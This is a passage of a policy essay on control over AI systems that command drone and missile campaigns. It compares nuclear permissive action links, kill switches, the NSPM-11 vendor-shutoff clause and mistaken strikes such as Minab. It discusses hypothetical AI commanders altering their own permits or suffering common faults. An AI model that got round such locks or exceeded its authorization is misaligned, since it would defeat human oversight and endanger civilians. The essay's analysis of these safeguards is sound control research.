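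Poland has fielded a conventional weapon with a lock, the shoulder-fired Grom anti-aircraft missile. Its government told investigators that the missiles have individual starting codes, according to a footnote in Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the War in Ukraine* (2021). The War Zone's *Poland Sold Shoulder-Fired Anti-Aircraft Missiles With Coded Locks To Prevent Unauthorized Use* calls this apparently the first confirmed case for a weapon of this kind. The missiles went to Georgia in 2007, and parts of some turned up in eastern Ukraine several years later, probably after Russian troops captured them. One launch tube was empty with its battery unit attached, so somebody may have got past the code, or Georgian soldiers may have fired the missile legitimately in 2008. Poland's newer Piorun missile "can be equipped with an authorization system", according to Defence Today, which suggests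 that the lock is optional.

The one confirmed case, the Grom, is thus an export. Like the American bombs in Europe, it was fitted with a lock on its way into foreign hands, and the 2003 pledge also addressed the danger of weapons in foreign hands. There was no comparable campaign to stop a country's own soldiers from firing their missiles without orders.

### Who would hold the switch

In 2014 the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with three army divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment. In response, Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, proposed in Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* that tanks and missiles should stop working after a set date unless they received a coded signal to continue. They would receive it routinely unless someone had stolen them. In a summary for Slashdot's *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS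 From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons* (2014), he suggested sending the signal about every six months and compared the idea to land mines that expire.

This design avoids much of the trouble with the Stinger, because a soldier in a hurry has nothing to enter, but it gives weaker protection than a permissive action link. ISIS could have driven its captured tanks until the next renewal was due, and a mutinous unit with a current code could use its weapons as it liked. Zittrain himself warned that the switch might fail, or that an enemy might learn to trigger it. He noted that tanks start without a key because soldiers lose keys, and that armies have accepted the risk of theft. He also worried that governments would export more weapons if they thought they could turn them off later.

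He considered three possible holders for the switch: the army that bought the weapons, the government that supplied them, and the United Nations Security Council. A switch held by the supplier would turn weapons into "a service rather than a product", and he expected many buyers to choose other suppliers. No government seems to have adopted the scheme.

Buyers' reactions to a rumour suggest that he was right about them. In March 2025 European newspapers speculated that the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. The Pentagon office that runs the programme replied, "There is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, 2025). Belgium's chief of defence and the Swiss defence department also denied it, according to OPB's *The F-35 could be a casualty of Trump's soured relations with Europe* (2025). The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, ruled it out because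 he predicted that using such a switch would end American arms exports, according to Ukrinform's *Pistorius rules out possibility of US 'kill switch' for F-35 jets*.

The worry persisted despite the denials, because a supplier can ground an aircraft in other ways. Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) pointed out that the F-35 needs constant upgrades that the United States controls. Nearly a year later, EurAsian Times (2026) described continuing fears that Washington might withhold software, mission data or spare parts.

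NATO allies accepted American locks in the 1960s because the bombs were American and would not have been there otherwise. A country that buys its own aircraft expects to decide alone when they fly, and sees a supplier's lock as a threat to its positive control. That is a good reason to refuse a supplier's lock, but not a lock whose codes the buyer keeps.

### A lock on the commander

AI command could bring back some of the conditions that made nuclear locks practical. Five thousand drones are too many for officers to unlock one at a time, but if the drones all take orders from the same software, officers could authorize the whole force through it. The cost per weapon would also be low. Unlike an artillery shell, any drone that an AI commander can direct already has a processor and some way to receive orders, so it could check a coded authorization with little extra hardware.

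Bondar and Mande support part of this reasoning in their paper for CSIS. They propose extending the official definition of an autonomous weapon to include command software, so that the whole chain from sensor to strike would count as a weapon system and face the same testing and accountability as a missile. They also argue that the armed forces should own the software that directs the drones, because a capability this important should not be held by a private company, just as the nuclear arsenal should not be.

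But their comparison with nuclear weapons is about strategic advantage, and they say little about unauthorized attacks. They want the United States to expand autonomy quickly, in exercises it controls, because they fear Russia will learn faster. Their safeguards are evaluation, training and analysis after each mission, and do not include a coded lock. A government could accept that command software is a weapon and still not want to lock it.

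The definition is also too broad to show where a lock should go. It would cover any software whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include a program that only sorts radar reports, and nobody could enter a code for every such step. The natural place for a lock is the point where attack orders are sent to the weapons. Testing the whole chain is still worthwhile, because a lock at the end cannot detect that an order resulted from a false report at the beginning.

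The United States also does not have a single point of control yet. CSIS describes separate command projects in the Army, Navy and Air Force, and drone makers that each sell software for their own machines, so a lock on one system would leave the others open. The shared system that CSIS recommends would be easier to lock, but a fault or an intruder in it would affect more weapons.

The lock itself could work like a permit. An officer, or two officers together, would write out what the AI commander may do and attach a digital signature, a string of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that any drone can check. Suppose one night's permit lets the AI send up to sixty drones against air-defence radars and missile launchers, inside a marked area, until six in the morning. The drones would enforce its terms in different ways:

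- After six o'clock by its own clock, a drone would refuse any new order to attack.
- A drone would compare its position with the marked area. If jamming left it unsure where it was, it would have to hold back, which gives the enemy a way to disarm it.
- To check that a target was a radar or a launcher, the drone would depend on image recognition, which can be wrong. This is the weakest of the limits.
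- No drone can know how many others have attacked. The officers would have to issue sixty single-use permits, or have a separate computer keep count.

None of this works if the AI commander can sign its own permits. People have to keep the secret key, and the check has to run in the drone or its launcher, where the AI cannot alter it. Otherwise the AI, or an intruder in its computer, might change the limits. For missiles, the Small Arms Survey also suggested that the code supply something the weapon needs in order to hit its target, because a thief can bypass a simple yes-or-no signal. This approach would suit drones too.

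Choosing how long a permit should last raises the always/never dilemma again. If it lasts an hour, an enemy can halt the campaign by jamming the radio for longer than that, much as Lemnitzer feared in 1962. If it lasts the full ten days of the mission, an AI that starts to go wrong may still have a valid permit for up to ten days. Officers could cancel the permit sooner, but jamming might block the cancellation. A permit for one night seems a tolerable compromise for attacks on airfields and radars, though it would not suit every kind of fighting.

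Even a perfect lock would not stop a bad plan that stayed within the permit. If the AI mistook grain lorries for missile launchers, the drones might make the same mistake and destroy sixty lorries, the most the permit allowed, under a valid signature. The AI might also waste every drone on decoys in the first hour, or target a radar whose loss persuaded the enemy that an invasion had begun. A drone cannot use a map or a clock to check many of the limits a general cares about, such as doing nothing that would bring a neighbouring country into the war.

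Officers can also defeat the lock by signing permits that are too broad. If they find nightly permits tiresome, they may start signing ones that last for weeks. If Blair is right that the Minuteman launch code was set to eight zeros, the Air Force left its crews with a code that protected nothing for years, even without the pressure of fighting a war.

### Who may switch off a fielded AI

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) tells the national security agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of an AI system the armed forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The agencies are to do this through contracts or other means. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant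 waivers of up to a year. The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, and it also orders a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

The clause followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. According to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Anthropic would not drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

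A ban on vendors' shutoff switches mostly protects positive control. A vendor is outside the chain of command, so if it cut off an AI commander during a campaign the president had ordered, it would block an authorized use. The ban might also help negative control a little, because an intruder who broke into the vendor's systems could no longer use its switch or quietly alter the model. The U.S. government is asking its AI suppliers for much the same assurance that European governments want from it about the F-35.

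However, the clause could slow a company's response to a dangerous fault in its model. The company may be the first to learn of the fault, perhaps because the same model has misbehaved for another customer. How much the clause would slow it down depends on what the government can approve. In the memorandum, the words about government approval come straight after "materially modify" and may apply only to modification. If so, a vendor could not keep the ability to disable a system, even for use with permission. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a looser ban, on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval". On that reading, a company could keep an emergency switch that worked only with the government's consent, rather like a two-person rule in which the company supplies one of the people.

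It is also unclear whether the clause covers a model that its maker has trained to refuse certain orders. If a refusal counts as preventing use, the clause applies to limits built into the software before delivery as well as to switches. Some of those limits would block lawful orders, and a government has reason to remove them. Others might stop an officer at the console from exceeding his authority, and removing those would weaken negative control. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks the memorandum doesn't settle who should set such limits, and would have Congress decide.

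So the clause mainly determines who holds negative control, and the government can still exercise that control itself. The Pentagon could already require signed permits for an AI commander. A president could also give the keys to a civilian agency, as Truman gave one custody of the early bombs, since the memorandum excludes only companies and adversaries. But the memorandum does not require a lock. It calls for "controllable" AI, meaning that people can monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An officer with a screen and an off switch could satisfy that definition, but he would be correcting the AI after it had begun an attack, whereas a permissive action link blocks unauthorized use beforehand.

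## The harm one unauthorized attack can do

A lock that prevents unauthorized attacks will sometimes block an attack the government wanted, so it is worth having only if the attacks it prevents would do enough harm. A nuclear warhead can destroy a city, which a conventional missile usually can't do. If that difference explains why states lock warheads, an AI that commands only conventional weapons would seem to need much less guarding, provided we count the harm weapon by weapon.

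### Weighing a safeguard

The argument from scale fits into a short formula. A safeguard is worth adding when

Δp × H > Δq × C

Δp is the fall in the chance of unauthorized use, and H is the harm such use would do. Δq is the rise in the chance that the weapon fails to act when ordered, and C is the harm that failure would do. The left side is the benefit of negative control, and the right side is the harm from weaker positive control. H and C need a common unit, and deaths can serve for a rough calculation, though they leave out lost wars and broken alliances.

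The figures here are illustrative. Suppose a warhead used without authority would kill 100,000 people and a missile would kill 20, and that a lock would cut the chance of unauthorized use by one in a million over the weapon's life. The lock would save 0.1 lives on average on the warhead and 0.00002 on the missile, a 5,000-fold difference. Suppose also that if either weapon failed when needed, ten people on its own side would die. The lock would then save more lives than it lost only if it raised the chance of failure by less than two in a million on the missile, or less than one in a hundred on the warhead. A government could therefore sensibly lock its warheads but not its missiles, even if it thought the two weapons differed only in how many people they would kill.

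The factor of 5,000 assumes that the lock cuts the risk by the same amount for both weapons, which is doubtful. Conventional weapons go wrong far more often, so there is more risk to remove. If better checks halved a missile's chance of hitting the wrong target, from one in a thousand to one in two thousand, they would save 0.01 lives per missile. A lock that cut a warhead's risk from one in a million to one in ten million would save 0.09 lives per warhead, which is only nine times as many.

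The harm from weapons failing to work when ordered can also grow with scale. In 1962 General Lemnitzer worried that missing codes could disarm a whole force, which matters much more than one dud. If an enemy attacked because it expected that to happen, millions of people could die. So the size of nuclear weapons gives a government reasons to care about both "always" and "never", and the formula favours "never" only if the lock rarely fails. Military services have argued over this trade-off. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* reports that when Sandia's engineers wanted environmental sensing devices on missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that another switch would make the weapons less reliable.

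### One in a billion

In the 1950s American officials tried to work out how much nuclear risk was acceptable, and their reasoning was much like the formula's. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a 1957 Sandia report held that accidental nuclear explosions should not be expected to kill more Americans each year than natural disasters did. Weaver describes an early Pentagon study that also used natural disasters as its guide and recommended limits of one accidental explosion in 100,000 years for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 years for the smaller atomic bombs. The limit for hydrogen bombs was 800 times stricter, which is good evidence that scale mattered to the people who set it.

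Sandia's report also questioned whether peacetime limits should apply in a full-scale war, when enemy attacks would kill far more people than accidents. It suggested accepting any wartime accident rate that did not seriously hamper operations. Conventional weapons do most of their damage in wartime, so this reasoning would give them a much looser limit even if they were as destructive as nuclear warheads.

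The modern standards date from 1968 and are named after Carl Walske, the Pentagon official who issued them. They apply before a weapon receives the signal that begins arming it. According to *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012), the chance that a malfunction causes a nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident in abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash.

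A one-in-a-billion chance of an explosion that would kill 100,000 people amounts to 0.0001 expected deaths per warhead. A missile that would kill 20 people could have a one-in-200,000 chance of going wrong and still meet that limit. American forces far exceed it in war. They struck over 13,000 targets in Iran in 2026, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), and one strike on a school in Minab killed at least 157 people. That strike alone amounts to about 0.012 deaths per target, some 120 times the limit. The comparison is a little unfair, because the warhead standard covers years of storage and transport while the missiles were being fired in a war. Still, the smaller harm per weapon does not by itself explain such a large difference in tolerance.

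The 1968 standards also fit the argument from scale less well than the earlier ones did, because they are the same for every warhead, regardless of yield. In Wolfgang's version, they cover any nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT, which is less than the explosive in an ordinary 155 mm artillery shell. By 1968 officials wanted to rule out practically any accidental nuclear explosion. They may still have been thinking about consequences, since Wolfgang argues that even a small nuclear explosion would be catastrophic for the people nearby and for the world's confidence in American control of the weapons. But a conventional shell exploding in a depot does not raise the same concern about confidence.

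These probabilities cover malfunctions, not disobedience. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 3150.02* (2014) sets a separate standard against deliberate launches without proper authority. It gives no number for that standard, perhaps because engineers can't test a crew's loyalty thousands of times, as they can a switch.

### Mistakes that armed forces live with

Conventional forces have repeatedly killed large numbers of civilians by mistake. Someone with authority approved most of these attacks, so they were not strictly unauthorized. But the attacks show how much harm a government will tolerate before it restricts its own weapons.

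On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the climbing Airbus for a fighter diving towards them. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft's altitude correctly, but the Navy's investigation concluded that crew members under stress had misread the data to fit the attack they expected. The Navy punished nobody, and the captain later received a medal for his period in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. The investigation recommended clearer displays of altitude and better coordination with civilian air traffic control, and the Navy began a research programme on how crews make decisions under stress.

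On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, killing 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières ran the hospital and had given the military its location. The crew was looking for a different building, which Taliban fighters had seized. They had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites, and a failed data link kept headquarters from sending it. When the targeting system pointed them to an empty field, they chose the hospital because it roughly matched the description of their target.

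The military's investigation found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement, the orders on when, where and against whom a force may use weapons. Kunduz therefore comes closest to unauthorized use of the cases here. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with penalties ranging from counselling to removal from command. None faced criminal charges. Commanders then required crews to load important data before take-off, so that they would still have it if a link broke.

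The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Some Iranian figures are higher. The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, but a fence had separated the two for about a decade. According to a preliminary military finding reported by the New York Times (2026), the United States was responsible, and American officers had set the missile's coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school a military target.

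The military had several chances to catch the mistake. An analyst had identified the school seven years earlier, Associated Press reported, but the information did not reach the people who developed targets. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) complained that the military kept revalidating the building as a target. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders also bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Cohen's sources said they did so for "expediency", so the commanders had a safeguard but decided that using it would take too long.

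In testimony to Congress in May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, instead emphasized that the school sat on an active cruise missile site, which he said made the investigation complex, as The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief* reports. By late July the Pentagon had not published any findings or announced any punishments or new procedures. In a letter on the U.S. Senate (2026) website, senators were still asking what it was doing to prevent a recurrence.

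One earlier safeguard had become weaker before the strike. Congress had told the Pentagon in 2022 to create a centre for protecting civilians, and Hegseth cut it sharply when he took over. A former branch chief there said the cuts stopped its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that American forces should not hit. Out-of-date targeting data was a much older problem. In 1999 outdated maps led the CIA to select the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a target, and the bombing killed three people. The agency's director told Congress that year that database maintenance had suffered because his staff was spread thin.

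After Iran Air 655 and Kunduz, the United States mostly tried to give people better information and didn't make weapons harder to fire. The penalties were also mild compared with those for the nuclear mix-up at Minot, where nobody was hurt but the Air Force's two top leaders lost their jobs. Armed forces accept some civilian deaths even when a strike goes to plan, which may make deaths from mistaken strikes easier to tolerate. Amnesty International USA cites official figures of at least 2,362 civilians killed in Iran between 28 February and 7 April, so deaths at the school account for about one in fifteen.

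### What part AI played at Minab

AI probably did not cause the mistake at Minab. Investigators considered whether AI or other software had caused it, but officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and the mistake was probably human. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion based on accounts from former officials and people who knew about the bombing campaign. The base was a fixed target that had probably been on American lists for years, whereas the military has mainly used AI to find moving or unknown targets. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since software can compare old and new satellite images and a web search would have turned up the school.

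AI played a large part in the wider campaign. Klare reports that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and suggests targets, to pick out priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven draws on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Software may therefore have moved the naval base up the list or helped officers approve targets faster than they could check them. No published evidence shows that it did either, and the official findings that might settle the question remain secret. The rush to hit targets early in the war seems to have mattered, but commanders could have rushed without AI.

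Better software might have spotted the sports field painted on the asphalt. But an AI commander that relied on the target database would have made the same mistake, and similar ones wherever else the database was out of date. Albergotti also warns that automation could "make deadly errors at scale".

### Five thousand weapons and one fault

Suppose the air campaign described earlier uses 5,000 drones and missiles, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of striking the wrong place, independently of the others. On average, five will do so. Now suppose the munitions always go where they are sent, but one AI commander directs them all and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a common fault, a single defect that sends them all to the wrong place. The average is still five, but now either none of the strikes goes wrong or all 5,000 do.

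| | Independent errors | One common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong strikes | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of no wrong strikes | Under 1% | 99.9% |
| Chance of 20 or more | Less than one in a million | One in a thousand |
| Wrong strikes if the fault occurs | Does not apply | 5,000 |

If each wrong strike killed 20 people, as in the earlier example, the common fault would kill 100,000, as many as the warhead. A lock on the AI commander that cut the chance of the fault by one in a million would then be worth as much as a warhead lock that cut the chance of unauthorized use by the same amount. The warhead lock looks 5,000 times more valuable only if harm is counted per weapon rather than per commander.

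The formula uses averages, so five scattered mistakes and a small chance of 5,000 count as equally bad. Governments might reasonably fear the common fault more. Five wrong strikes in a month would be a familiar kind of disaster, while 5,000 would use up the force's ammunition and could bring another country into the war. If harm rose with the square of the number of wrong strikes, the average harm would be about 30 units with independent errors and 25,000 with the common fault. The square is arbitrary, and anyone who thinks that each death matters equally may reject it. But it seems right to use some penalty that grows faster than the number of wrong strikes once the losses are large enough to decide a war.

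The example probably overstates the danger, though, because a campaign takes time, while a warhead does its damage at once. If officers noticed the fault after the first day of a thirty-day campaign and stopped the AI, it would have misdirected about 170 munitions and killed about 3,300 people. A permit that let the AI use only sixty drones a night would limit that toll to 1,200. Many of the munitions would also land in empty places.

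How much this helps depends on how quickly people find out. Associated Press reports that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of a school at Minab, but that it took time to verify what had happened. According to Cohen, the first two stages of the standard damage review, which looked at whether the strike had hit its intended target, were complete within a week. In a week the imagined campaign would use nearly 1,200 munitions. Faster checks could therefore save many lives under an AI commander, but would be no use after a nuclear explosion. To that extent, an AI commander needs a lock less than a warhead does, provided somebody is checking the results.

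Copies of the same software are more likely to make the same mistake than thousands of people are. In July 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Human forces also have shared faults, as when the decision to bypass the database warnings in Iran exposed every target with old intelligence at once.

Nuclear engineers learned that safeguards can fail together. In January 1961 a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb came down under its parachute. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms, Weaver writes. A single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Four independent safeguards would hardly ever come so close to failing together, but a bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft goes through much of what it would in a real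 attack. Sandia's engineers later tested components in fires and crashes and found more shared weaknesses. Circuit boards could melt and form new connections, and wires on opposite sides of a warhead could end up touching.

After that, designers took more care to make safeguards fail for different reasons. Wolfgang explains that they combine two independent systems, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, to reach one in a million. They do this partly because nobody could verify a single one-in-a-million system by testing, which would use up far more parts than the weapons would ever need.

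A military that wanted similar confidence in an AI commander might use a second AI to check the first. That would work only if the two made different mistakes, and they may not. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A clock or a map in the drone would be a cruder check, but it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the AI. A person might also notice something the AI had missed. However, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI.

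Setting the safety target for the whole system would also help. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose this for AI in nuclear command, with a limit such as one accidental launch in ten million years. Analysts would start from an initial error, such as an AI reporting a missile attack that isn't happening, and estimate the chance that each later safeguard fails to catch it. An AI commander could have a similar limit for each campaign. But Saltini and Pan admit that nobody may be able to calculate such risks with confidence. A calculation that treated related safeguards as independent would also repeat the mistake of Goldsboro.

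Leaders might not take the risk of a common fault seriously until one happened. Weaver describes how a run of nuclear accidents without a nuclear explosion encouraged the belief that the weapons were already safe enough. Past success would be equally weak evidence that an AI commander was safe. A commander with a one-in-twenty chance of a catastrophic fault in each campaign would still get through ten campaigns without one about 60% of the time.

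### Drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Some analysts think the scale of a drone attack already justifies treating large swarms like nuclear weapons. A United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction in 1948 as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, argued in 2020 that armed and fully autonomous swarms fit the last category because they could kill on a large scale and can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the related argument that a few people could launch a million autonomous weapons if the weapons don't need individual supervision, whereas every rifle needs someone to fire it.

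Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, disagreed in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017). He thought armies would find ways to defend against small drones, some as simple as a net, and that governments would not let terrorists obtain them by the million. Drone production and defences have both grown enormously since then, so experience has not clearly favoured either side. Another objection is that the label would cover too much. American bombers killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945 with ordinary incendiaries, yet nobody classes incendiary bombs as weapons of mass destruction.

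The Tokyo raid supports Russell's argument in one respect. Conventional forces could already do as much harm as the warhead in the example, and they did not need coded locks to prevent unauthorized raids on that scale. But the raid took about 280 bombers and well over 2,000 airmen, and a rogue commander would have had to get most of them to go along. The number of people needed was itself a form of negative control. An AI commander would remove much of that control, whatever the drones are called.

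### When a conventional attack could start a nuclear war

A conventional attack can also do far more harm than its explosives do if it leads to nuclear war. Suppose a wrong strike kills 20 people and has a one-in-100,000 chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 100 million. The expected toll from escalation is then 1,000 deaths, fifty times the direct toll. These figures are again illustrative, and nobody can measure the chance of escalation accurately. But even a very small chance can outweigh everything else on the left side of the formula.

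The danger is greatest where conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, which James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls entanglement. A country might attack a radar to help its bombers get through. If the other side also relies on that radar for warning of a nuclear attack, it could think that the enemy was preparing a first strike. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck Russian early-warning radars, and American officials told Kyiv they were concerned. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons then or in June 2025, when Ukrainian drones destroyed some of its long-range bombers. Those attacks suggest that the threshold is higher than some people feared, though two cases can't rule out a one-in-a-hundred chance of a nuclear response, let alone one in 100,000.

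India's response to an accidental missile launch is a small example of how governments see this risk. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew about 120 kilometres into Pakistan before it crashed. Nobody died, and Pakistan did not retaliate, but India dismissed three air force officers whom an inquiry blamed for departing from standard procedures. By contrast, the US Navy punished nobody for the 290 deaths on Iran Air 655. The two countries may simply discipline officers differently, but a missile that lands in a nuclear-armed neighbour's territory is dangerous even if it kills nobody.

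An AI commander would make this risk harder to manage because it might not know which targets are sensitive. States keep the details of their nuclear command secret, and a depot or a radio station that looks ordinary may be part of it. People could forbid the AI to attack the sites they know about, or keep it out of whole regions. The tightest controls would then apply to particular targets and places, and the AI would be comparatively free to fight an enemy with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally.

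## The speed of conventional battle

Armies may hand decisions to AI because people are too slow. Feaver and Geers found that the speed of a possible nuclear attack helped push presidents to predelegate authority to use nuclear weapons. Similarly, an officer who has to approve every conventional attack could lose a battle while reviewing the requests. This argument is stronger for decisions that must be made in seconds than for those that can take days.

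### How long each decision takes

A sea-skimming missile that flies at 300 metres a second and comes over the horizon 27 kilometres from a ship will reach it in 90 seconds. A missile three times as fast would take 30 seconds. In that time the crew can do little except let an automatic system fire or stop it. People make the important choice earlier, when they decide whether to switch the system on and what it may shoot at.

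Forces may have only minutes to attack artillery and moving targets. A modern self-propelled gun can fire a few rounds and drive off before return fire lands. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews launched Scud ballistic missiles from lorries and hid the lorries so quickly that the US Air Force's postwar survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. An officer can approve an attack on such a target in time only if he is at his screen, the communications link works and he already knows what to check.

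Planning takes much longer. American air forces have traditionally prepared each day's missions on a cycle of about 72 hours. Fixed targets, such as bridges and fuel depots, will still be in place when the cycle ends.

| Decision | Time available | What people can do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down an incoming missile | Seconds to about a minute | Stop an automatic system, at best |
| Hitting a gun or a mobile launcher | Minutes | Approve or refuse, if someone is ready and in contact |
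| Hitting a bridge, depot or airfield | Hours to weeks | Check the target properly |
| Planning a campaign | Hours to days | Compare plans and change the limits |

The AI commander in the imagined air campaign would do most of its work in the lower half of the table. It has ten days to keep the enemy's air force on the ground, and runways are fixed targets. It would also hunt missile launchers, a task in which minutes matter. Speed is therefore a very good reason to let a ship's defences fire by themselves, a fair reason to let an AI commander hunt launchers without asking for approval, and a poor reason to let it choose which airfields to attack without asking.

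### Nuclear weapons that needed no call to the president

In American air defence in the 1950s, the need to fire nuclear weapons quickly conflicted with negative control. Anti-aircraft weapons of the time were inaccurate, but a nuclear warhead could destroy a bomber without hitting it. In February 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended making such warheads the main armament of air defence. The panel thought that the time between detecting bombers and having to fire would be too short to get the US president's permission. It therefore asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads", according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

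President Eisenhower gave that authority in April 1956. It covered the United States, its territories and the air defence zones off its coasts, according to the National Security Council executive secretary's 1958 summary in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. The armed forces put it into effect through engagement rules dated 7 December 1956, cited in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. Weeks later the Air Force declared its first nuclear air-to-air rocket, the Genie, ready for use. By 1961 air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal.

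Earle Partridge, then the general in charge of continental air defence, described the arrangement to a news magazine in 1957. He said that if a hostile aircraft was in the system, he could use any weapon he had "without reference to anybody". He added that his people would probably be on the phone to Washington when the weapon went off. The interview's headline referred to a two-hour warning of a sneak attack. Two hours would have allowed time to call first, but the defenders could not count on getting all of it, and they wanted to hit bombers as far out as possible.

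Eisenhower allowed this much latitude only with defensive weapons. He thought using them against military targets far from civilians was "a very much less serious matter" than other nuclear use, according to the National Security Archive. The Killian panel had estimated that firing every air-defence warhead would release about as much energy as a single strategic weapon.

He took far more care over a wider set of instructions, which he approved in late 1959. They let a few senior commanders use nuclear weapons to retaliate for an attack on the United States or to save major forces abroad, when they could not get a decision from the president in time. The instructions came with several limits:

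- A commander had to make every effort to consult the president first, so far as he could without losing his command.
- His authority lasted only until he could reach the president again, as the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* records.
- If Soviet troops attacked American forces abroad, he could strike those troops but could not automatically attack Soviet territory.
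- Authority could go no lower than the commander of a numbered army, fleet or air force.

A 1957 draft also required commanders to report any use of nuclear weapons to the president immediately (Wellerstein, 2020, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*). Eisenhower went over the wording several times. At one meeting, he objected that giving the decision to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out" (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*).

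His successors were uneasy but kept the system. McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate facing a large Russian attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. By January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara feared that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and had decided that predelegation was against the national interest. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve updated instructions "basically the same" as Eisenhower's, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

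During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Joint Chiefs took back some of the authority. They told air defenders around Florida to use only conventional warheads unless events elsewhere pointed to a wider attack. General John Gerhart, who ran North American air defence, pointed out that in most places his Nike-Hercules missile units had no conventional warheads. The Pentagon checked and found only two at each of 34 sites. The battalion on its way to Florida had conventional warheads on all 72 of its missiles, so the order was workable there, but across the rest of the country it would have left the batteries with almost nothing to fire. An army that had replaced its planning staff with an AI commander might have a similar problem, because if the general switched the AI off, nobody would be left who could do its job.

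The need for speed can therefore outweigh negative control even for nuclear weapons, and it should do so more easily for conventional ones. Still, the air-defence warheads were also small and meant for use high in the air, so Eisenhower may have delegated their use as much because the likely harm was low as because time was short. He also delegated where the possible harm was greater, but on much narrower terms. By that standard, an AI commander would be allowed to act without approval sooner when defending an airfield than when choosing targets in an enemy country, where it would also face more conditions.

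### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode unless an operator stops it. The automatic logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but the Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to trust it after the Patriot engaged Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, warned in 1992 that this trust would cause trouble.

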